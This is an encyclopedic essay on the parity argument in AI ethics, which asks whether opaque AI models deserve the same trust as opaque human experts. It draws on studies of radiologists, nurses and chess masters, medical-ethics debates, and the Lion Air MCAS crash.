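# The parity argument: if opaque human experts are trusted, why demand explanations from AI models?

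## What the parity argument claims

In the philosophy and ethics of artificial intelligence, the parity argument is the claim that a model whose answers nobody can explain deserves as much trust as a human expert who is right equally often. Many machine-learning models, above all deep neural networks, compute their answers using a vast number of numerical settings acquired in training. Usually neither their users nor their developers can say why a given input led to a given answer, so regulators, ethicists and clinicians often demand explanations. Defenders of the parity argument reply that human experts often cannot say why their judgments are right either, and that people rely on them anyway because they usually are right. Some writers call this the double standard argument or the equal opacity argument. In this debate, a judgment is opaque if its actual causes are unknown to those who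 rely on it, and perhaps also to the one who made it.

### Three expert judgments

Radiologists who read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, report that some images look bad immediately, before they have found anything specific. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed experienced radiologists mammograms for half a second and asked how sure they were that the patient should come back for further examination. The radiologists distinguished normal from abnormal images much better than chance. In an interview with WBUR (2016), a member of the team said they were right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when asked to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast, they did no better than chance. They could also identify abnormal cases better than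 chance, though less accurately, from an image of only the patient's other breast, which had no tumour, so they cannot have been responding only to a lump they might have pointed to.

The finding about location is disputed, because *Finding cancer in mammograms* reports that radiologists could locate abnormalities better than chance after a quarter of a second. Evans and colleagues also insist that nobody should diagnose from a glimpse. The experiment isolates one part of a radiologist's judgment, while patients rely on all of it.

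Nurses describe something similar. *Implementing Evidence‐Based Practice in Critical Care Nursing* quotes one as saying, "Sometimes, you just know when something isn't right, even before the vitals change." Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, measured how accurate such worries are. Nurses at one hospital scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, over 31,159 patient-shifts. Reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 380 of the 492 deteriorations that the nurses had flagged. A patient with the top score had a 5.8 percent daily risk of transfer to intensive care, against a baseline of 0.15 percent. However, the nurses nearly always called a colleague when their worry rose, which may itself have caused some of the transfers, and the study could not distinguish hunches from a deliberate reading of the signs.

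Chess masters often see a strong move as soon as they see the position. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, asked 63 players, from candidate masters to world class, to evaluate positions after a short look. Skill accounted for 44 percent of the variation in their errors. But masters calculate too. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, describe an experiment in which the stronger players stuck with the first move they mentioned 73 percent of the time in easy positions but only 22 percent in hard ones.

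The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of competence tacit knowledge. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, people can recognise a familiar face but can rarely say which features they recognise it by. His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), describes a medical student who at first sees little in a chest X-ray beyond heart and ribs, but learns to see the signs of disease by looking at many images while experienced radiologists talk about them. Tacit knowledge need not stay opaque. Evans and colleagues found that the signal in the mammograms lies mostly in the fine detail of the tissue, which the radiologists could not have told them.

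### The argument in steps

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, brought the argument into medical ethics, and Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made a related case about algorithmic decisions in general. Versions differ, but a full statement needs five steps:

1. Some expert judgments on which people rightly rely are opaque.
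2. What justifies this reliance is the experts' track record: the measured share of their past judgments that proved correct, on cases whose answers became known.
3. So opacity alone does not make reliance on a judgment unjustified.
4. Some models have track records as good as those of experts on the same task.
5. So, unless a relevant difference separates models from experts, demanding explanations only from models is a double standard.

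A double standard holds one party to a stricter demand than another when no relevant difference between them justifies it. The parity argument therefore depends on whether human experts and models differ in a relevant way. It puts the burden of naming such a difference on people who demand explanations only from models, but it does not show that any particular model deserves trust. Defenders of parity suspect that many of these people cannot name a relevant difference. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think that people object to unexplained algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

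Critics have somewhere to push at every premise. Against the claim that expert judgment is opaque, they can point out that experts often know more about their reasons than the striking cases suggest. The grandmaster who calculates can recite the calculation. In the critical care study, a practitioner stepped in early for a patient whose warning scores were normal but who looked unusually drowsy and pale, and those are reasons, even if modest ones. (Psychological experiments give grounds for doubting how accurate people's accounts of their own choices are.)

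A different objection to the premise about track records is that something else may justify trust in experts. People may be right to rely on radiologists because radiologists are trained and licensed, colleagues check their work, patients can question them, and courts can hold them liable. Hardly any patient has seen a doctor's error rate. If track records are not what justifies trust in experts, an equal record does not show that a model deserves the same trust.

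It is also hard to establish that a model's record is as good as an expert's. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that models can do very well on test data and then fail in use, because conditions have changed or because the model relied on an incidental feature of the data. Even with good data, the comparison depends on which group investigators choose. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) lists the options for a diagnostic model: the population at large, the local community, legally protected groups, or patients with one disease. A model could do better than doctors for one of these groups and worse for another.

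Other critics accept all of this but argue that there is a relevant difference between humans and AI systems. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, holds that the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person, and comparatively safe, while those of AI systems vary and change quickly. On this view, the same amount of opacity is more dangerous in a model.

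### What makes reliance justified

Getting from the premises about experts to the claim that opacity is no bar requires a theory of justification, and there are two candidates. On the reliabilist standard, a belief is justified if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not anyone can explain how. Juan Durán and colleagues have adapted this idea to computers under the name computational reliabilism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes a formulation by Durán and Karin Jongsma, in which researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results because the algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results". By the same standard, a doctor who acts on a nurse's worry is justified if nurses' worries are usually well founded.

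The standard still requires someone to establish that the process is reliable, and a good score on a single test set would not be enough. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists the kinds of evidence Durán accepts: sound design and maintenance of the algorithm, its grounding in scientific theory and expert assessment, and its acceptance by scientific communities after scrutiny.

Under the explanationist standard, relying on a judgment also requires access to the reasons or causes that make it correct. London, who argues against imposing this standard on medical AI, traces it to early work on expert systems, programs that imitated specialists by following explicit rules. The computer scientist William Swartout wanted such a system, or the expert using it, to justify its advice by showing how it followed from knowledge of causes and accepted rules of practice. By this standard,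 the doctor at the bedside would want to hear about the drowsiness and the pallor and to know why they matter.

Clinicians differ on whether they need explanations to trust AI. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) collects interview studies in which one doctor would trust an AI system after a good randomised trial. Another doctor complained, "I have no idea what it's thinking," when a system flagged tissue that seemed perfectly normal.

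The parity argument is stronger for diagnosis than for scientific understanding. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that both track a phenomenon perfectly, one by sharing its real structure and the other by a structure of its own. Their track records are identical, and a faithful explanation of each would correctly describe how that model works. A scientist couldn't tell from the record or the explanation which of the two models she has. So a track record may support the belief that a patient has cancer without supporting any belief about how the cancer arose, and the parity argument needs only the first kind of belief.

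### Three distinctions

Whether models are exactly as opaque as people matters less than one might expect. Hill reconstructs the argument of Zerilli and colleagues with the premise that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so that version would fail if models turned out to be more opaque. The version that rests on track records would survive, because it requires only that opacity be tolerable in a judge with a good enough record. Nor is equal opacity enough to justify trust, since two equally opaque judges may both be too opaque for the job. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) recasts the demand for explanation as a demand that humans and machines give justification "to an extent", well short of full transparency. How much justification is needed will depend on the task, and in science it may not require an account of anyone's actual thinking. *The Future of AI is Many,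 Not One* (2026) argues that a scientist's published reasons were never meant as a faithful report of how the scientist thought, and that groups of differing models could supply the same kind of public reasons by exposing one another's disagreements.

A justified belief about a person is also different from a legitimate decision about them. Suppose a model forecasts reoffending as accurately as experienced judges do. An official may then be justified in believing that a certain defendant will probably reoffend, but the defendant can still ask what entitles a court to detain someone on grounds that nobody can state. The model's accuracy does not answer that question. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* treats reliability as only one of the things people want from consequential decisions. They also want decisions to follow the rules of their community, and a public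 institution that uses opaque models may put the legitimacy of its power in doubt. The people affected also can't be expected to check reliability themselves, because that takes statistical training. All five steps of the parity argument concern reliance on a judgment. To reach a conclusion about what may be done to someone, a defender needs the further premise that a well-supported belief is enough to justify acting on it, which is contentious in courts and welfare offices.

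Finally, parity could be restored either by demanding less explanation from models or by demanding more from humans. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes where the second option leads. If medical ethics includes a principle against unintelligible and unaccountable decision-making, and clinicians make such decisions all the time, then they violate medical ethics all the time. The paper calls this "principle overreach" and rejects it as too great a revision of how ethicists have always seen ordinary practice. It also denies that clinicians are as unintelligible as models.

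The long acceptance of a practice is weak evidence that it is sound, though, and hospitals could ask somewhat more of their staff without condemning them. Jones, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, interviewed nurses and doctors at a hospital in Perth, Australia. They found that most nurses reasoned about deteriorating patients but rarely voiced that reasoning, and they propose trying out a space on the observation chart for writing it down. But a rule that nurses may not call for help until they can explain their worry would throw away some of the warnings that Romero-Brufau and colleagues found so accurate.

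### Outputs that carry their own check

Some outputs fall outside the argument because nobody has to trust their source. A machine-checked proof is the clearest example. The author, human or machine, writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter how the author found it or how often the author has been wrong before. People still have to trust the checking program and whoever confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

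The parity argument concerns judgments that people must act on before they can check them. A biopsy will show whether a radiologist's suspicion was right, but only after someone has acted on it, and a nurse's worry is valuable because it comes before the proof. Chess has judgments of this kind as well as ones that can be checked immediately. Anyone patient enough can verify a forced checkmate by working through the replies, but a master's sense that White stands slightly better has to be taken on trust, or checked with a chess engine that must itself be trusted.

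### How medical ethicists divide

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed the reasons ethicists give for and against requiring explanations from AI-based clinical decision-support systems (AI-DSS). They found 44 peer-reviewed articles in English from 2016 to 2024 that take a position. Of these, 27 argue that explainability is not a general requirement and 17 argue that it is. Ten of the 27 say the answer may depend on context, such as the risk involved or whether patients have any alternative, which leaves 17 articles on each side without that qualification. Some of the articles share authors, so these counts are at best a rough guide to how many ethicists hold each view.

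The parity argument is also only one of many reasons given for the permissive position. Freyer and colleagues attribute it to four articles. Six articles, which may overlap with those four, object that post hoc explanations, produced after a decision is made, add uncertainty and may create false confidence. Three articles on the opposing side call the comparison with human medicine inapt. The first argues that the evidence for a model's performance is more likely to be confounded than the evidence for a drug whose workings are unknown. The second argues that a doctor's social environment broadly explains the doctor's decisions, and the third that doctors, unlike opaque models, can offer at least some useful information about how they decided.

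Most of those who would not require explanations would still require other safeguards. Many want statistical validation and openness about risks and benefits, and Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm want patients to have enough information about a system's data, biases and performance to contest its recommendations. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is stricter than most of these articles propose. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk and requires that the people overseeing them be able to interpret their output correctly, and Freyer and colleagues read this as a requirement of explainability. They think researchers could resolve part of the disagreement by comparing how opaque clinicians and AI systems actually are.

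## The case for holding models and experts to one standard

### Results without theories

London's defence of opaque medical AI starts with Aristotle, who compared two people with different kinds of knowledge about health. The empiric knows from experience to prescribe chicken but cannot say why it helps. The theorist knows only the general truth that lean meat is healthy. A complete science of medicine would combine the two and prescribe chicken because it is lean. But Aristotle thought that empirics often get better results than theorists, and that someone who can have only one kind of knowledge should choose knowledge of particular cases.

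Structural engineers work from a nearly complete science. An engineer who designs a bridge knows how the site, materials and expected loads will affect it, can simulate its behaviour, and can tell a client which choices are negotiable and why. London thinks that people who demand explanations from medical AI expect doctors to understand their treatments as well as this engineer understands the bridge, although medical knowledge of causes is far too patchy for that. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain.

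Acting on a theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Many people likewise expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one trial, participants at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease and died more often than the control group, so the investigators stopped the trial early. London concludes that the results of careful trials often deserve more trust than the theories that inspired them.

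These cases show that a plausible explanation can't replace a test, but explanations may still help someone who also tests. Nobody has to choose between explanations and testing unless making a model explainable makes it less accurate. London mainly objects to the view that hospitals should accept a less accurate model in order to have one they can understand.

### Unknown mechanisms and opaque judgments

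Not knowing how a drug works is different from not knowing how a doctor reached a judgment. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium may not know how it works in the brain, but can still justify the prescription by citing the diagnosis, the trials, and the patient's resemblance to the trial participants. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review 34 publications and quote a critic who calls the lithium comparison inapt for this reason. Doctors know which factors they weighed, so they can ask whether a patient of a different age or ethnicity should get the drug. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can do much the same with an opaque model by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. That works for age and ethnicity, but not for features the data doesn't record.

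The drug examples support one premise of the parity argument, that a good record can justify reliance even when nobody can explain the success. But a drug's measured success may carry over to new settings better than a model's. Another critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model for diabetic eye disease that beat expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. Blackman and Veerapen blame such failures on the algorithm and its training data. They think open development practices would reveal the weakness, and point out that an explainable model can also fail to generalise.

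Medical equipment is a weaker parallel. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) present arguments for and against explainable AI in intensive care, and note that clinicians use MRI scanners without fully understanding them. But physicists and engineers do understand scanners, so the example shows only that the users of a device need not understand it when other people do.

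Another of London's examples bears on parity more directly, because the clinicians in it do what the machine does. Patients in the clinic often differ from the people in trials, for instance in age or in their other illnesses, and clinicians adjust treatment using associations they have picked up between patients' characteristics and outcomes. It may be unclear what information they used, whether their implicit model is accurate, or whether equally qualified colleagues would agree. London says this model is in "the neural network in the clinician's head", where other people often cannot access it.

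Clinicians' adjustments are judgments, but they lack the measured record that drugs have, and London admits that their accuracy may be unknown. The parity argument needs judgments with a measured record, such as the nurses' worry scores. Without such a record, London's example suggests instead that hospitals should test clinicians as strictly as they test models. London partly accepts this. He wants well-designed studies to compare people and machines when they perform the same task, and he counts it as an advantage of models that investigators can readily measure and improve their accuracy.

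### Accuracy and the asthma case

A less accurate diagnostic model misses more diseases or sends more healthy people for further tests. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk. This objection applies only where the simpler model is less accurate. Blackman and Veerapen cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that deep learning must predict better than interpretable models, and Abgrall and colleagues say that the difference is often minimal on the structured data typical of medicine.

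London also doubts that people who ask for interpretability know what they mean by it. If they mean the ability to rationalise a decision afterwards, people and models both already have it. If they mean that a human could step through every calculation, deep networks fail, but so do most human decisions. An intermediate sense is knowing which features a model relies on, which London thinks can mislead. For example, one model that predicts hospital readmissions associates a recorded negative cocaine test with higher risk. Knowing this does not tell a doctor what the test indicates about the patient or how to prevent the readmission.

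Critics of opaque models often cite a pneumonia case. In London's account, Rich Caruana and colleagues had a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. Hospitals usually send such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowers their death rate. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would send home people in great danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma.

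London draws a different lesson from this example. The ranking was correct as a forecast of who would die under standard care, and a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care. It was wrong only as a forecast of who would die without treatment. The data could not support that forecast for any patient, because every recorded outcome reflects the treatment the patient received. Correcting the weight for asthma would leave the same mistake for every other group that gets extra care. London therefore proposes asking which decisions a data set can support, and validating the model for those decisions.

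London's argument is persuasive about the cause of the error but less so about how anyone would notice it. The model would have scored well on past records, because intensive care had shaped the outcomes in those records too. A trial could have exposed the danger only by withholding intensive care from some people with asthma. A researcher who saw the odd weight could have spotted the problem without endangering anyone. London can reply that asking how the records came about would have been enough, but in practice a surprising weight may be what prompts people to ask. Inspecting a model can therefore help people notice errors, even if it is a poor basis for trust.

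### Approving models for particular uses

London proposes rules that resemble drug regulation. Just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, they would restrict each AI system to tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate. Developers would test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings, and look for situations in which its accuracy breaks down. Before deployment, trials would compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits would continue afterwards. London argues that such rules would also protect people from arbitrary power, one of the fears behind the demand for explanations, because nobody could use a system for a purpose unless it had been shown to be fit for it.

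Insisting on patient outcomes answers the objection, which Blackman and Veerapen record, that a more accurate model does not necessarily make anyone healthier. Clinicians respond to an algorithm's advice differently from how they respond to their own judgment or a colleague's, so the model's accuracy alone may be a poor guide to how patients fare. A trial of the model in use would measure the combined effect of its advice and the clinicians' response.

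Several later writers have taken up London's approach. Evidence-based medicine requires clinicians to appraise the evidence for a treatment critically, and Blackman and Veerapen argue that clinicians can appraise an opaque model's development and testing in the same way. Their argument covers only tools that advise clinicians, and they find the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling. Abgrall and colleagues recommend giving clinicians fact sheets on a model's purpose, the source of its data, how developers validated it and when it may fail.

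*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) applies London's point to language models that write out reasoning steps with their answers. It warns that clinicians may mistake these steps for real reasons and wrongly think they understand the tool. Ideally, clinicians would know which kinds of cases the tool is more likely to get wrong, and that knowledge comes from measuring its performance.

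### What people ask of human officials

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues for parity mainly in decisions by judges and public officials. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if they were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers in these areas cannot provide this kind of transparency either.

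They describe the explanations people do give using a scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three "stances" for explaining and predicting behaviour. An explanation from the physical stance refers to matter and the laws that govern it. One from the design stance refers to how a thing is built and how its parts work together. Dennett's example is a child who can operate a video recorder because she knows what the buttons are designed to do, though she knows nothing of the physics. An explanation from the intentional stance refers to beliefs, aims and reasons.

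Zerilli and colleagues imagine Mary, who stays home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This intentional explanation is a good one, although it leaves out her brain. A design-level explanation would describe how the mechanisms in her brain produced the decision, and a physical one would describe the electrochemical signals and billions of neurons involved. Neither would help her friends understand why she stayed home. A judge's reasons for a sentence involve more beliefs than Mary's but are of the same kind. The judge can say which factors weighed most heavily but not how the brain assigned the weights. As far as Zerilli and colleagues know, nobody has ever required a design-level explanation from a human decision-maker. They therefore see a double standard in proposals to make models explainable by tracing their internal processing.

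They think existing methods can give rough equivalents of intentional explanations for models, and they illustrate these with a car insurer that sets prices by algorithm. The insurer could tell a driver how strongly each factor, such as age or night-time trips, affected the prediction. It could describe a similar past customer, or give the share of drivers in the same age group who got the cheapest rate. It could also tell the driver that they would have qualified for that rate if they had done no more than 10 percent of their driving at night.

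A list of factors resembles human reasons less than Zerilli and colleagues suggest. Mary's explanation works because it reveals what she believes and wants, so her friends can judge whether she decided sensibly. A driver who hears that night trips raised the price has learned about one influence on the result. That influence becomes a reason only when the insurer adds that driving at night leads to more accidents, which isn't in the list of factors. Still, Zerilli and colleagues are right that the driver has little use for a description of the network's internal processing. An engineer looking for a fault in the network might need one, which suggests that the right level of explanation depends on who is asking and why.

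### Bias, and when a stricter standard is fair

Critics often cite bias as a reason to demand more transparency from machines. Zerilli and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of bias. Intrinsic bias is part of a system's structure and rules of operation, or comes from inputs that permanently change them. Extrinsic bias comes from faulty inputs that have no lasting effect once corrected. They argue that racial prejudice in people is often intrinsic, because it is rooted in emotions such as fear and tends to survive contrary evidence. They think extrinsic bias is the bigger problem in machines. For example, a face recognition system trained mostly on white faces might reject Asian people's passport photos because it wrongly classifies their eyes as closed, and a more varied training set would fix this.

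That classification fits deep networks badly. Training data determine a network's weights, and the weights govern how it handles every later input, so bias from training data looks intrinsic by the paper's definition. In practice, though, developers can retrain a network on better data, while evidence often fails to change a prejudiced official's mind. Even retraining has limits. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the records of discriminatory policing inherits the prejudice of the people who made them, and adding more groups to the data would not remove it. Their more modest conclusion still holds. Because people and machines are both biased, the mere existence of bias does not justify asking only machines to be transparent.

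They support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and disagree with others only about the form it should take. They think the scrutiny a decision gets should depend on what is at stake. Parole decisions and medical screening call for both certification and regular performance checks, while certification may be enough for a system that recommends products. They answer the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people by pointing out that a supreme court can too. Greater reach raises the stakes and so calls for more scrutiny, whether a person or an algorithm decides.

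Zerilli and colleagues also concede that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulators should then hold machines to the best that machines can do. They see no similar case for stricter standards of explanation, since to their knowledge nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. But Blackman and Veerapen note that it is technically possible to describe the inner workings of even the most complex model completely, though the description may be too unwieldy for anyone to understand. Nobody can yet do the same for a brain. If researchers learned to make such descriptions intelligible, the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues would support stricter standards of explanation for models than for people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend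 a double standard outright for two kinds of situation.

### An inflated picture of the human mind

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, traces many criticisms of deep networks to a bias he calls anthropofabulation, in which people judge non-human minds by human standards and exaggerate how well humans meet them. The idea comes from research on animals. Psychologists have compared children who sat in a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. People who assume that human performance never depends on such support can easily overlook how unfair this comparison is.

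Comparisons with machines can go wrong in the same way. Critics say that networks need millions of examples where a child needs one, but Buckner estimates that ten minutes with a new toy gives an infant tens of thousands. He counts both the infant's many views of the toy and the brain's later replays of the experience during sleep. Critics also call networks alien for confidently labeling images that look meaningless to people, but the networks had to pick a label from a fixed list. When the psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone gave people the same kind of forced choice, they predicted the networks' labels with high accuracy.

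Buckner is similarly suspicious of the charge that models are opaque. To find out what a unit inside an image-recognition network responds to, researchers can generate the picture that activates it most strongly. The results are often chimeras, such as a "pig-snail" or a "camel-bird", which make the network's processing seem incomprehensible. Yet researchers who applied this method to a neuron in a living monkey's brain got similarly strange pictures. Introspection doesn't show people what their single neurons respond to, so they don't notice anything like this in themselves.

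Buckner thinks critics confuse what caused a decision with whether it was correct, because they assume that people who justify a choice are reporting its causes. His evidence against this assumption includes experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made. He adds that listeners may not even prefer to hear the true causes. Upol Ehsan and colleagues built a system that attached justifications from human players to a neural network's moves in the video game *Frogger*. Participants preferred these justifications to more causally accurate accounts, such as a readout of the system's confidence values.

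Buckner concludes only that human minds share any fundamental interpretability problem that networks have. He allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines anyway.

*Justifiability and AI* (2026) uses a similar distinction to argue that a justifiable model can be trusted even if nobody can explain it. Philosophers call the reasons for which someone acted motivating reasons, and the reasons that count in favour of an action normative reasons. According to the paper, an effective explanation of a model's decision would have to supply motivating reasons, which is impossible, but a justification needs only normative ones. How far this supports parity depends on what counts as a normative reason. If it must be something about the individual case, such as a visible sign of disease, the radiologist's half-second impression fails the test, as do many models. If a good track record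 is enough, the claim is close to the reliabilist standard.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, restates the parity argument mainly for military AI. Wood writes that humans are "fundamentally opaque" and that trust has arguably never required transparency. Wood relies on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that when people ask whether they can trust someone, they may be asking whether that person is reliable, capable, ethical or sincere. An opaque weapon system could qualify as reliable and capable by passing tests in many conditions, and as ethical, in a loose sense, by holding back when civilians are at risk. Wood does not claim that it could be sincere. Sincerity concerns the motives behind what someone says or does, so on this one point insight into the other mind does seem to matter.

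Wood proposes that soldiers think of themselves as handlers of such systems, as they are of dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind and knows that it may disobey, but develops a feel for when it is likely to misbehave. This trust is based on familiarity rather than a measured track record, so the system must stay the same long enough for the handler to get to know it.

### Why the double standard feels right

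Defenders of parity need to explain why so many people find the double standard natural if nothing justifies it. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, describes three experiments in which Bonezzi and colleagues tested their view that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. In the first, online participants read about a human expert or an algorithm estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in an MRI scan, or choosing whom to hire from a video interview. They then rated how well they understood the decision process, and in all three scenarios they claimed to understand the human better. Other participants had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide before they gave their ratings, an exercise that makes people more realistic about what they know. Their ratings were lower for both, but the drop was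 larger for the human, and in some cases the gap disappeared.

The other two experiments tested whether people assume that experts think like them. In one, some participants learned that non-experts find it easy to assess the risk of reoffending. They became more confident that they understood the human expert, but their ratings of the algorithm did not change. In the last experiment, participants who reflected on how they differed from a radiologist claimed to understand the radiologist less, while reflecting on how they differed from an algorithm did not change participants' view of it.

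Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, report the same illusion in medicine, from five experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes the design of one. Participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the way the examiner would do this, wrote an explanation, and rated their understanding again. Only the ratings for the human fell significantly. In figures the team presented in 2020, the average fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the human, and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Writing an explanation narrowed the gap between the two ratings by more than a third but did not close it, so the illusion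 may explain only part of the gap.

In two further experiments, Cadario and colleagues showed some participants a diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm assesses a mole. According to the 2020 figures, the diagram almost eliminated the preference for a doctor in one experiment, reducing the gap in willingness to use a doctor rather than an algorithm from 0.57 points to 0.01. In the other, it only roughly halved the gap, from 1.08 to 0.58. Participants who saw the diagram in that experiment claimed to understand the algorithm almost as well as the doctor, so some of them evidently had other reasons for preferring a doctor.

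These studies measure how well members of the public feel they understand a decision, not how well experts can explain themselves or whether clinicians share the illusion. A demand for explanation can also have a psychological cause and still be justified, since people can want the right thing for a bad reason. Young suggests another possible cause, which is that people may take an expert's career as evidence of sound judgment because reaching a position such as judge takes years of competition. If so, a solid track record might reassure them about an algorithm too.

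The findings can also support opposite policies. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that holding more accurate algorithms to stricter standards of transparency than people may harm social welfare. Boston University suggests instead that rules requiring explanations could make patients more willing to use medical algorithms. A field study by Cadario and colleagues supports that prediction. They ran two versions of a Google advertisement for an app that detects skin cancer, which appeared 14,013 times in total. The click rate was 6.36 percent for the version that mentioned that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles with those of cancerous ones, and 3.29 percent for the version that did not. The result is also a reason for caution, because neither version gave any information about how often the app was right.

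## The case that machine opacity is a different kind of opacity

People may overestimate how transparent experts are, but one can argue for holding AI to a stricter standard without making that mistake. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that nobody can fully explain human decisions, and Hill grants for the sake of argument that AI is no less transparent than people. All three still think that machines are opaque in a way that justifies the stricter standard.

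### A plane crash and two kinds of explanation

In a 2022 paper, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue against the view of Zerilli and colleagues that intentional explanations, which cite beliefs, aims and reasons, are enough for both people and algorithms. Their "argument from determination" uses the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS lowered it by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail.

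The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, reviewed the aircraft and found that false readings from a single sensor had activated MCAS. The pilots could counteract it with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the hinged surface that normally raises and lowers the nose.

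An intentional explanation of the crash would be that MCAS "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. The decision was sensible given that belief, but the belief was false because the sensor was faulty and the design relied on that sensor alone. Intentional explanations leave out how a system is built, so this one leaves out the design flaw. Many different designs could have produced the same "belief", and engineers who want to prevent another crash need to know which one did. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that some algorithmic decisions require a design-level explanation. They suspect one is needed whenever a technical detail makes a device malfunction.

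This somewhat understates what intentional explanation can do. People often explain a false belief by its source, such as a judge's belief in a lying witness. Someone could likewise say that MCAS "trusted" one sensor and never compared it with the aircraft's other sensor, which comes close to naming the flaw. But talk of beliefs would not reveal the five-second reset or the fixed size of each command, both of which made the false reading much more dangerous.

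The design was not the only cause of the crash. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. One problem was that someone had miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair and nobody had noticed. An intentional explanation of MCAS would leave that out too.

### Why ask more of machines than of people?

If design-level explanations matter just as much for people, the Boeing example does not support a double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh admit that such explanations sometimes do matter for people. Some patients with a neurological disorder have coprolalia, which makes them shout obscenities involuntarily. An observer could predict the swearing by supposing that the patient wants to insult people, but the correct explanation is the disorder. So we may need a design-level explanation when something goes wrong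 in either a person or a machine, which seems to restore parity.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that such explanations are easier to get for machines. Engineers can inspect an algorithm's architecture, while neuroscientists cannot yet say how a brain's wiring produces beliefs and intentions. Zerilli and colleagues agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. If machines can be more transparent than people, then by that principle they should be held to a higher standard of transparency.

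Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can design algorithms as they like but cannot easily rewire a brain. They argue that people are therefore more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person decides, and should hold the algorithm to a higher standard. These arguments establish only a default, and Günther and Kasirzadeh allow that other considerations might override it, for example where a strict rule would keep a powerful opaque model from producing a breakthrough. They also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack.

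A defender of parity could accept much of this. If an explanation is easy to produce, there is good reason to ask for it, but it does not follow that relying on a well-tested model without one is unjustified. This argument supports stricter disclosure rules for developers, while the parity argument is about whom people may trust.

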